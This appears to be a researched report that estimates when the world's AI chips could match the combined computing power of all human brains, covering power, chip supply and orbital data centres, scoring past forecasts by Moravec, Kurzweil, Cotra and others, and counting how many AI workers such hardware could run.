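In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total. It projected 945 terawatt-hours for 2030 and about 1,200 for 2035. These amounts equal average draws of 47, 108 and 137 gigawatts.

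AI accounts for a growing part of that. Epoch AI's *data centers* covers 99 AI sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI thinks its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Scaling up the 20.4 gigawatts gives about 44 gigawatts worldwide, with a range of 26 to 68. Sites typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, so AI probably uses around 31 gigawatts, a little under 1% of the roughly 3,500 gigawatts the world's power stations generate.

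If spending keeps growing 70% a year and the cost per watt stays flat, power use will grow at about the same rate. AI's share of the world's electricity would then pass 1% in 2027 and 10% in 2031. In 2030 AI would use an average of about 260 gigawatts, more than twice what the agency projected for data centres of every kind. The agency made its projection before the spending of 2026, so it may well be too low. But to supply 260 gigawatts for AI in 2030, power companies would have to add generation and grid connections much faster than they have been planning to.

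At today's efficiency, the all-humanity machine would need more power than the world generates. At the CMOS limit, it would need about 60 gigawatts including cooling, well below the official projection for 2030. Electricity, like construction cost, stops being an obstacle only if engineers get close to that limit.

### Factories, memory and construction time

The machine would also require enough factory capacity to make its chips. A silicon wafer 30 centimetres across yields about 60 chips the size of an H100, so 8 billion of them would take 130 million wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, can process about 17 million wafers a year across all its factories. Making the machine from H100s would therefore take about eight years even if every factory could produce them, and many can make only older, simpler chips. If a wafer provided 100 times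 as much computing by 2050, the machine would need about a month of TSMC's present output.

Memory looks harder. Eight billion H100s have 640 exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of memory. Manufacturers ship around 35 exabytes of DRAM a year, so producing this much would take about 18 years at the present rate. That is the easier case, where the machine runs many copies of a few models. If each of eight billion brains needed its own 300 terabytes to store its synapses, the total would be 2.4 million exabytes, or about 70,000 years of present production.

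A new plant for advanced chips costs more than $20 billion and typically takes three years or more to build and bring to full output, so manufacturers must decide on capacity long before they know whether the boom in demand will last. Chip factories are also concentrated in a few places. Almost two-thirds of the recent growth in trade in computing hardware came from Taiwan and South Korea, according to IMF figures in Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026). A war or blockade affecting Taiwan could set computing growth back by years.

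Data centres are quicker to build. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site typically takes about two years. At New Carlisle, workers began clearing land in February 2024, and seven buildings with 300,000 H100-equivalents were running by June 2025. The site reached 818,000 by October 2026, and Epoch AI expects about 1.7 million by March 2028. Delays are still common. Microsoft lowered its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, even though it had more customers than it could serve.

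Delays of two to five years matter a lot for a forecast to 2030 but much less for one to 2050. At the CMOS limit, the all-humanity machine would need as much IT power as about 38 sites the size of today's Colossus 2, which the industry could surely build in 24 years.

### What forecasters conclude for 2030

Epoch AI says that the main trends in AI hardware and investment appear set to continue through 2030. Its paper *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined four constraints in more detail: power, chip manufacturing, training data and delays in communication between chips. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chip supply the tightest limits. That is about 400 times larger than the training run for Grok 4. The paper's central estimate was that manufacturers could supply 100 million H100-equivalents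 for such a run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The central estimate is about an eightieth of the all-humanity total.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz and colleagues, extends the growth of the largest machines to 2030. The leading one would then have two million chips, perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Pilz and colleagues thought the power would be the hardest requirement to meet, and that companies might spread a training run over several sites as a result. Colossus 2 would need 13 times its computing power to match the 2030 machine, and the total for all human brains is another 400 times higher.

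The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a large international group of experts, is less specific. It says AI progress could plausibly slow by 2030 because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its present pace, or speed up sharply if AI begins to accelerate its own research.

None of the three covers 2050. They check whether known suppliers, planned factories and power projects can support a few more years of growth, and that information doesn't extend close to 2050. All three could be right about 2030 even if the trend breaks in 2033.

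### Could AI pay for its own growth?

The spending ceiling assumes that world output keeps growing by a few percent a year. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, drops that assumption and lets AI change the size of the economy. It works as a loop:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and algorithms. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.
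2. More effective compute for training lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do at work. More for inference lets more copies work on each of those tasks.
3. The economy combines AI, human labour and capital to produce more output.
4. Part of the extra output goes back into computing, and the loop repeats.

If AI can do most tasks, each round can be larger than the last, and growth accelerates. Several things slow this growth in the model: building up capital quickly costs extra, tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest, and hardware efficiency has a limit. The model's final ceiling of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year is too high to prevent computing from reaching the all-humanity total.

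By default, the model assumes a single planner who knows the future and invests for everyone's benefit. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about what AI will be able to do, which generally reduces investment. The model leaves out the supply of training data and treats all algorithmic progress as a single number. It is better suited to showing what would follow if computing automates work than to estimating how likely that is.

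AI can raise economic output, and some of the extra output can be reinvested in computing, but so far this loop is too weak to detect. In an IMF scenario where AI investment is higher than expected and pays off sooner, AI raises world output by 0.6% by 2029, according to the China Securities Journal's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). That would be about $870 billion a year. If the world continued to put 0.8% of its output into AI, only about $7 billion of the gain would go back into computing, less than 1% of what companies invest in AI now. For the loop to finance further growth, AI would have to raise output by tens of percent, or its owners would have to capture and reinvest most of the gain.

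Epoch AI also argues that if the leading AI companies eventually use nearly all the world's AI chips, worldwide AI investment would have to more than double every year to keep their computing power growing fourfold a year. If investment doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $128 trillion in 2034, roughly equal to world output today.

### The case for a slowdown

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made one of the most detailed cases for slow progress in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They listed ten events that would all have to happen by 2043, estimated the probability of each one given the earlier ones, and multiplied them to get 0.4%. For the two events that concern hardware, they estimated a 16% chance that the cost of running an AI that does human-level work would fall below $25 an hour, and a 46% chance that the production of chips and power would grow enough.

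Whether the first has already happened depends on how much computing is taken to equal one brain. An H100-equivalent at New Carlisle costs $48,000 and lasts about six years, so running it all the time costs roughly $1 an hour, including electricity. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the hardware therefore costs 1/25 of the $25-an-hour threshold. At 10^20 FLOP/s it would cost $100,000 an hour, and it would still cost well over $25 an hour at the CMOS limit. So much of the disagreement about hardware cost is about how much computing a brain represents. The calculation leaves out whether software exists that can do the work.

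On production, 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power sold looks better than their odds suggest. But lower costs do not always reach customers. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in 2026 because demand grew faster than supply.

Multiplying ten probabilities is also risky, since a low estimate for each step can make almost any outcome look impossible. The paper's argument about the limits on energy efficiency is more convincing than its final estimate of 0.4%.

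### Data centres in orbit

Some companies propose to avoid the limits on land and electricity by putting AI chips in space. A satellite in the right orbit has sunlight almost all the time and needs no grid connection. So far there is very little AI hardware in orbit. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100, which later ran a small language model. The same month, Google announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites.

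Google's researchers estimated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram for launching a satellite to cost about as much as electricity for a data centre on the ground. They thought this was possible by the mid-2030s. SpaceX has suggested that satellites could supply 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne. At that rate, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 10,000 tonnes and cost $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram. At $2,000 per kilogram, which is closer to today's prices, the launch would cost $20 billion, compared with the $12 billion that Epoch AI estimates for construction on the ground.

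Even if launches were free, about two-thirds of the cost would remain, because the servers cost as much in orbit as on Earth. They would also be hard to repair and awkward to cool, since a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and has to radiate it. Each square metre of a flat panel at 20°C radiates about 840 watts from its two sides combined, so a gigawatt would need at least 1.2 square kilometres of panel.

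Orbital data centres could therefore help if permits and grid connections become the main obstacle to building on the ground. They would do little to reduce the cost of chips or memory. At the CMOS limit, the all-humanity machine would also need so little power that there might be no reason to put it in space.

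## When the all-humanity total would be reached

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for one brain's tasks, the world's AI chips would together match all human brains between 2032 and 2045, depending on how fast computing grows. The table gives dates for each of the three machines, calculated from 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025, the 1.5 million that Epoch AI attributes to the largest data centre in November 2026, and the 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s that $1,000 bought in late 2025.

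| Machine | FLOP/s per brain | 37% a year | 49% a year | 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips | 10^13 | 2031 | 2030 | 2027 |
| World's AI chips | 10^15 | 2045 | 2041 | 2032 |
| World's AI chips | 10^17 | 2060 | 2053 | 2037 |
| Largest data centre | 10^13 | 2039 | 2036 | 2031 |
| Largest data centre | 10^15 | 2054 | 2048 | 2036 |
| Largest data centre | 10^17 | 2068 | 2059 | 2041 |
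| $1,000 of chips | 10^13 | 2091 | 2077 | does not apply |
| $1,000 of chips | 10^15 | 2106 | 2089 | does not apply |
| $1,000 of chips | 10^17 | 2120 | 2100 | does not apply |

The 37% and 49% columns assume that spending on chips stops rising. The 2.5-fold rate includes rising spending, so it cannot apply to a fixed $1,000.

The dates in the first two columns are probably a little late for the world's chips, because spending is still rising. Starting the projection from 39 million H100-equivalents in late 2026, after a year of 2.6-fold growth, moves the central dates from 2045 to 2043 and from 2041 to 2040.

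The dates in the last column are probably too early. To reach the central total in 2032, buyers would have to spend nearly $7 trillion a year on chips alone, about 5% of world output. Energy efficiency has been improving by 26% to 40% a year, and at those rates the machine would draw 660 to 1,250 gigawatts, roughly a fifth to a third of what the world's power stations generate now. Reaching the total for 10^17 FLOP/s per brain in 2037 would require more than half of world output, so that date can be ruled out.

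On a more believable path, sales would grow 2.5-fold a year until 2030 and after that only as fast as chips get cheaper, so chip spending would level off at about $2.6 trillion a year. The world's chips would reach the central total around 2035. They would then draw roughly 240 to 620 gigawatts, compared with about 31 for AI today, so a shortage of electricity could easily delay this by several years. At 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, the same path would reach the total in the late 2040s.

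The central dates for the world's chips all fall before the limits of CMOS would stop computing from getting cheaper, in about 2042 at 49% a year and 2047 at 37%. Most of the dates after 2050 assume that another technology has replaced CMOS by then. Population growth hardly changes the dates. With ten billion people instead of eight, the date at 49% a year would be seven months later.

The three machines would reach the all-humanity total decades apart because they start with such different amounts of computing power. The world's stock has ten times the computing power of the largest data centre, and a tenfold gap takes about six years to close at 49% growth a year. The stock has about 170 million times the computing power that $1,000 buys, and that gap takes 47 years to close.

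At the central value, $1,000 of chips would reach the all-humanity total after another 63 years of growth at 49% a year, or 67 if the money also had to cover a share of the building and its power equipment. Those chips would draw 27 gigawatts at the CMOS limit. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, another $1,000 would pay for about 1.3 seconds of electricity.

### Published estimates of the world's computing power

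In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) projected the world's AI computing power to 2050 to estimate how many "digital minds" it could run. These are AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence.

Shiller starts from Nvidia's announcement that it had sold 3.5 million Blackwell chips. He assumes this was 75% of Nvidia's capacity and that Nvidia supplies 80% of the world's AI computing power. This gives annual production of five to six million chips, or about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which is close to the roughly 10^22 that Epoch AI's data imply for 2025. He also assumes that chips last five years and that a third of those remaining go out of use each year after that. If production stayed constant, the stock of working chips would level off at seven or eight times annual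 production.

His five scenarios differ in how long chips keep improving and how far spending rises. He gives figures for every fifth year, and the last column below interpolates between them.

| Scenario | Gain in computing per dollar | Gain in spending | World stock in 2050 (FLOP/s) | Reaches 8 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | none | none | 1.0 × 10^23 | never |
| Rather conservative | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.0 × 10^24 | never |
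| Moderate | 16-fold | 10-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | about 2035 |
| Rather optimistic | 64-fold | 25-fold | 4.0 × 10^26 | about 2033 |
| Highly optimistic | 512-fold | 50-fold | 3.1 × 10^27 | about 2033 |

Shiller illustrates the method with a round figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s for 2050. This is a little below his figure for the moderate scenario, although the assumptions he states for that scenario multiply out to only about 1.6 × 10^25. In the moderate scenario, annual chip spending reaches about $1 trillion by 2032 and then levels off. The scenario therefore resembles the path above on which spending stops growing, and it reaches the all-humanity total at about the same time.

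The scenarios span more than four orders of magnitude, and Shiller says no single one deserves much weight. The highest looks unachievable with CMOS. At the CMOS limit, 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP/s at 16 bits would take about 11 terawatts for the chips alone, three times what the world's power stations generate now. Shiller notes that a 512-fold gain is well below the theoretical limits of other technologies, but one of those technologies would have to be in mass production by the 2040s.

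Shiller expects well under eight billion human-sized minds, even in the moderate scenario. He assumes that digital minds will use between 0.001% and 10% of peak computing power. If each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the hardware in that scenario could run between 325,000 and 3.3 billion of them. He expects demand to limit their number more than hardware does.

A decade earlier, *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016) divided the world's computing power by that of a brain. Grace put the world's hardware at 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The brain estimates she collected ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. At the median, all the world's computers together matched between a hundred and a couple of thousand people. Grace compared this to the staff of a project that spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages. With hardware growing 25%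 a year, the number of human equivalents did not reach the world's population within 50 years in her most plausible projections.

Her hardware projection has been fairly accurate. Growth of 25% a year from her higher figure gives 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s for the end of 2025, and AI chips alone had reached 1.5 × 10^22 by then. Her dates differ from those above mainly because of the brain estimate. If we replace 10^18 with 10^15, her higher hardware figure and growth rate give a crossing date of about 2055.

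### Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a draft report on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch AI, her framework treats computing as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model, and when some developer could afford that many. Her answer therefore applies to a single training run rather than the world's stock of chips.

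She estimated the training requirement from several "biological anchors". Some use the computing power of a human brain to estimate how much training a model of that size would need. The most extreme anchor is the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution. For the second half of the forecast, she projected the price of computing, the most a developer would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the FLOP needed.

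On hardware, Cotra assumed in 2020 that one dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and that the amount would double every 2.5 years up to a maximum of 10^24. An H100-equivalent that costs $50,000 and runs for six years at a third of its peak speed, the utilisation she assumed, supplies about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, not counting electricity. Her 2020 figure was therefore about three times too low, and the 3.8 × 10^18 she used in a 2022 update was about three times too high. Both are good forecasts for a quantity that changes this quickly.

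A doubling every 2.5 years is growth of 32% a year. At that rate, if spending stayed flat, the world's AI chips would match all human brains in about 2048. $1,000 would never buy that much computing power, because even at her maximum it would buy about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 500,000 times too little.

The report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a later essay about it. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. The most important of her several reasons was that she had set a lower threshold for transformative AI. She now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could then speed up all the remaining work.

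*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the report's inputs with what happened between 2020 and 2025. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on harder problems. Effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

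A 2023 successor to Cotra's model gave 2043 as its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do everything people can do. With the measured growth rates, the same model gives 2030. Nobody can check that date yet, so it doesn't show that the method works. But the change does show that an accurate hardware forecast still leaves the date very uncertain. Cotra got the price of computing roughly right, yet one software input, which she said she had spent the least time on, moved the date by more than a decade.

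### Scoring Moravec, Kurzweil and Kelly

Moravec and Kurzweil both predicted how much computing $1,000 would buy, so we can check that part of their forecasts directly. They counted instructions or calculations rather than 16-bit FLOP, so a few-fold error means little.

| Forecast | Operations per second for $1,000 | Late 2025, or projected at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 by 2030 | 9 × 10^13 in 2025 |
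| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 in the 2020s | 9 × 10^13 in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 by about 2020 | 9 × 10^13 in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^17 in the early 2030s | 1.5 × 10^15 at the end of 2032 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^26 in the mid-2040s | 2 × 10^17 in 2045 |

Moravec's hardware forecasts were very good. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he also predicted that before 2010 a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second, his estimate for a human brain. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that this happened in 2008. Moravec's brain estimate is low but could still be right.

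If Moravec was wrong, his mistake was inferring ability from hardware. No computer program in 2008 could hold a sensible conversation, however large the machine it ran on. People disagree about what he predicted. Yudkowsky reads the book as forecasting human-level AI around 2010. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on the essay, thinks Moravec meant between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Another commenter cites a passage about "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028. On that reading, the forecast could still turn out nearly right.

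By 1998 Moravec had raised his brain estimate to 10^14 and expected that much computing to be available for $1,000 in the 2020s. He thought serious research could begin once the hardware was cheap, and he allowed time for the software to follow. His 1999 Scientific American article, *Rise of the Robots*, says that robots with this much computing power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. The hardware arrived about when he expected, and 2050 is still 24 years away.

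Kurzweil did much worse on hardware. In 1999 he predicted that $1,000 would buy as much computing as his estimate for one brain, but in 2025, five years after the date he gave, it bought 1/220 of that. If computing per dollar grows 49% a year, it will reach his figure in 2039. He also expected a hundredfold saving from neural-network calculations, but this is unlikely to close the gap, because AI chips are built for those calculations and their present speed already includes much of the saving. Part of the shortfall comes from his high estimate for the brain. With an estimate of 10^15, $1,000 bought 1/11 of the computing needed in 2025.

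He had some reason to expect faster progress. AI Impacts reported a series, built largely on Moravec's data, in which computing per dollar grew 77% a year from 2000 to 2014. But a 2017 AI Impacts page found that the price per FLOP/s of the cheapest hardware was falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, after falling tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century. Even a steady rate of improvement would have fallen short of his curve, which accelerates.

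AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out the calculation in his 2005 book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world spends about $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, so each year's production adds at least 10^26 calculations per second.
3. That equals his total for all living human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10^26, and a year's production is a billion times the human total.

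Kurzweil called the last step the singularity, a profound and disruptive change in human capability, and dated it to 2045. His spending forecast was right, and possibly too low, since AI investment alone is already approaching $1 trillion a year. But his forecast for the price of computing was wrong. At 49% annual improvement, $1,000 in 2045 would buy about 500 million times less computing than he predicted.

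The inference from computing power to ability is also weak. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never explains why a billionfold surplus should be the threshold for disruption. If a year's production matched all human intelligence in the early 2030s, that would seem disruptive already. He also compares all living brains with one year's production of computing when he should use the total stock, though this error is small if chips last only a few years.

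Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. The failure of his price curve does little to weaken the 2029 date, because a single H100 already provides one brain-equivalent at the central value and AI companies can afford far more than $1,000. The 2045 date is harder to defend because it came from a price forecast that is now far off.

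Kelly's forecast of a planetary computer was about the world's stock of hardware. In the 2007 post on The Technium, he rated the machine at one human brain by comparing the web's 55 trillion links to synapses. To pass six billion brains between 2020 and 2040, as he expected, it would have to double in power every 5 to 12 months. The only rate he gave was a doubling every couple of years "at the minimum", and at that rate the machine would not reach six billion brains until about 2072. He thought growth would be faster because both the number of devices and the connections between them were rising, but he didn't calculate how much faster.

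A year later, Kelly (2008), in *Infoporn*, put the machine's speed at 12 million teraflops, or 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and predicted that it would match all seven billion human brains by 2040. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the machine of 2008 was already equal to 12,000 brains, not one. To match seven billion by 2040, it would have to grow 52% a year from 2008. Growth from Kelly's 2008 figure to the AI chips of late 2025 has been about 50% a year.

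So Kelly may be right about the date, although his brain estimate was off by a factor of about 10,000. That would be partly luck, since he could not have foreseen the boom in AI chips. He also expected the connected devices and their users to become a single intelligence, which has not happened.

### Yudkowsky's objection to this kind of forecast

Yudkowsky thinks that dating AI from the computing power of brains does not work, even when the hardware forecast is right. In his account, the arrival of human-level AI depends on three things:

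- how much computing power is available
- how much researchers know about building minds
- how much computing a mind needs at each level of knowledge

Only the first follows a curve that anyone can extend. Moravec extended it very well, but that didn't help him because he knew almost nothing about the third.

The brain's computing power is the amount that one particular design uses. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would date human-level AI to the first computer that used 20 watts. Yudkowsky argues that operations per second are no better a guide, since a computer uses them differently. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so when a person recognises a face in half a second, the brain can take at most about 100 steps one after another. It makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once, whereas a chip can do a billion steps in sequence. A fast sequential machine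 can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse often fails, so he is confident that a skilled builder could match a brain with fewer operations than the brain uses.

He also cites Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away. The median forecast in Cotra's 2020 report was close to 2050, about 30 years away.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had already answered part of this in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he treats Cotra's calculation as a rough upper limit. If developers could afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force in 2050, someone will probably have done it by then or found a cheaper way. A new method would only make the date earlier. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he adds that Platt's law fits past forecasts poorly. He also thinks Moravec's forecast was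 impressive for 1988, when most people would have said that human-level AI was nowhere close.

The upper limit holds only if brute force would work. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and expected that scaling up the GPT-3 design to the size of a brain would give something like the next model in the series, "but not much better". AI models have since improved far beyond that, which counts against him, but their developers also changed the method. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen 14 points a year since "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers this change too small to count as the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. His claim that AI would probably arrive well before 2050 has held up better than his doubts about scaling.

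Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, replied that computing deserves the most attention because it has changed the most, growing by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI, objected that better algorithms can do things that older ones could not do with any realistic amount of computing. For example, she doubted that 1960s chatbots could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

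Experiments with chess programs give each of them some support. Christiano compared a modern program with the one that won the world computer championship in 1995. Modern algorithms could have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing, whereas modern hardware would have made the same computing well over 1,000 times cheaper, so hardware contributed more to matching the 1995 standard. Software matters far more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the 1995 program can't play that well on any affordable machine. Hardware's share of the progress therefore depends on the level of ability being considered, and no program has reached the levels that matter for 2050.

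Yudkowsky's objection affects what we can infer from the crossing dates, but not the dates themselves, which are only about FLOP/s. For a single brain, Karnofsky's argument at least concerns a known level of ability, since people do their work with the computing power of one brain. No comparable example exists for eight billion brains combined into one machine.

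## Running and training AI on such a machine

Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of the late 1990s, which cost tens of millions of dollars, were within a factor of a hundred of matching one human brain. He expected their owners to save them for physical and mathematical problems that no human could solve, rather than tie up a $20 million machine to make one imitation human when millions of real ones were cheaply available. He thought machines would do human work only once they cost less than humans, which he took to mean about $1,000 for an artificial brain.

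Grace (2015) replied that an artificial brain would be worth buying for far more than $1,000. A $1,000 brain that lasted three years and worked 40 hours a week would cost $0.16 an hour and could earn several hundred times that. A computer that did $50-an-hour work day and night for three years would earn about $1.3 million, so Grace expected someone to build one by the time it cost about $1 million. On the price trend she used, the cost would fall to $1 million a little over a decade before it fell to $1,000.

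Grace has the better argument, provided the computer can do the work. By her figures, hardware matching Moravec's estimate for a brain cost only $3 an hour in 2015, but nobody had software that could make it do a person's job. Software can now do some of the tasks in such a job. One example in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* is a debugging job that takes a software engineer an hour. The engineer costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, costs $1 to $10.

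Companies now write emails and computer code with data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars, which Moravec thought they wouldn't do. He compared the price of a whole machine with that of one person, but a data centre serves millions of people at once, so the cost of each task matters more. Other uses compete for the hardware, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* lists recommender systems, biology and robotics among the likely ones.

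Moravec was much more accurate about how companies would prepare the software. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to learn from big training sets. The makers would then copy the results into many cheaper machines.

### Fifty billion workers

A language model writes one token (a word fragment) at a time. For each token it performs about two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter, meaning every stored number it uses for that token. A model with 10^12 active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. The all-humanity machine has a peak speed of 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. If it achieves about an eighth of that in practice, it has 10^24 usable FLOP/s:

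tokens per second = 10^24 ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^11

At 10 tokens per second each, that is enough for 50 billion AI workers running at once, or about six for every living person.

Ten tokens per second is close to the speed of human thought. Epoch AI assumes that people think at 380 words per minute, which it converts to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about eight per second. The machine could also run 24 hours a day, so its 50 billion workers would put in as many hours as 150 billion people working eight-hour days.

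Each AI worker uses 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of the central estimate for a human brain. This is probably both because a model can do a worker's thinking with much less computing than a brain uses, and because 10 tokens per second leaves out a lot of what a brain does, such as controlling a body, seeing continuously and learning from each day's experience.

### Testing the assumptions

The assumed model is large by recent standards. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. With a model in that range, the machine could run between 170 billion and a trillion workers. The share of peak speed that chips achieve matters less than model size. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% when running models, which gives 20 to 120 billion workers at the original model size.

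The number of tokens in an hour of work is harder to estimate. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has measured token use on software tasks with known human completion times. On tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to a million tokens, or 28 to 280 per second of the person's time. At those rates the machine could run only 1.8 to 18 billion workers. Other tasks need fewer tokens. For example, GPT-5 translates text using far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

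Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. To write a token, the chips must read every active parameter from memory. At one byte each, 10^12 parameters fill 13 H100s, which can read them all about 43 times per second. A single conversation would get 43 tokens per second, although the chips could do the arithmetic for 6,500. Operators solve this by batching, which means reading each parameter once and using it for many conversations. With about 150 conversations in a batch, reading the parameters takes no longer than the arithmetic.

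Batching doesn't reduce the memory needed for context, which is the text a worker has read and written so far. The model stores data about every earlier token and uses them to process each new one, and workers with different contexts can't share these data. At 100 kilobytes per token, a plausible figure for a large model, a worker that produces 10 tokens per second needs 29 gigabytes to keep an eight-hour day of its own thoughts in context. Eight billion H100s have 640 exabytes of memory, enough for 22 billion such workers, or about four billion if each keeps a five-day week in context.

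Generating tokens faster makes the memory problem worse. An H100 can read its whole memory about 40 times per second, so the machine runs out of memory space first at 10 tokens per second, but bandwidth first at 100. Epoch AI notes that bandwidth is the usual limit when models write with long contexts. Moravec observed that computers have generally had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and he thought machines with too little memory were fast but limited to small programs. An H100 has about one byte for every 12,500 FLOP/s.

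The owner would also need computing for training and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses about 44% of its computing to run models and the rest for these purposes. The same split would reduce 50 billion workers to 22 billion. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* similarly objects to forecasts in which developers train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies on it, because the copies would also need chips for their experiments.

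These corrections don't address whether a copy can do the job. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said they now give AI work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that none of the six models it tested on its own staff's tasks met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its index of AI capabilities. Fifty billion copies of models like these could do an enormous amount of certain tasks and still be unable to replace one ordinary office worker.

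### Published counts of AI workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about seven million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It first estimated GPT-5's daily token output in two ways. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day, and a count based on ChatGPT's messages gave about 20 trillion. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion. That is equivalent to 80 million workers if each produces tokens at the speed of human thought, or 2.4 to 24 million at the rates in METR's tasks. The estimate of seven million is a compromise between these two ways of converting tokens to workers.

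The all-humanity machine would have about 8,600 times as much usable computing as OpenAI had for running models. Scaling up Epoch AI's figure by that factor gives 60 billion workers, close to the 50 billion estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because Epoch AI assumed a smaller model but more tokens for each hour of work. Scaling its interval the same way gives a range of 3.5 billion to 2.6 trillion workers.

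01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates a world total of only 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026. One of its three methods calculates how many could be hired with the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay the main AI providers. Its typical digital employee writes 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 per second, which is 12 times Epoch AI's rate for human thought. This faster rate probably explains much of why its world total is no higher than Epoch AI's figure for one company. At 100 tokens per second, the all-humanity machine could do the work of 21 billion people on a 40-hour week.

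Forecasts for the next few years are higher. In a passage quoted in *Counting AGIs*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects the clusters of about 2027 to be able to run millions of copies of the model they trained, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the chips now being built could support more AI agents than the US has workers, which would mean well over 150 million.

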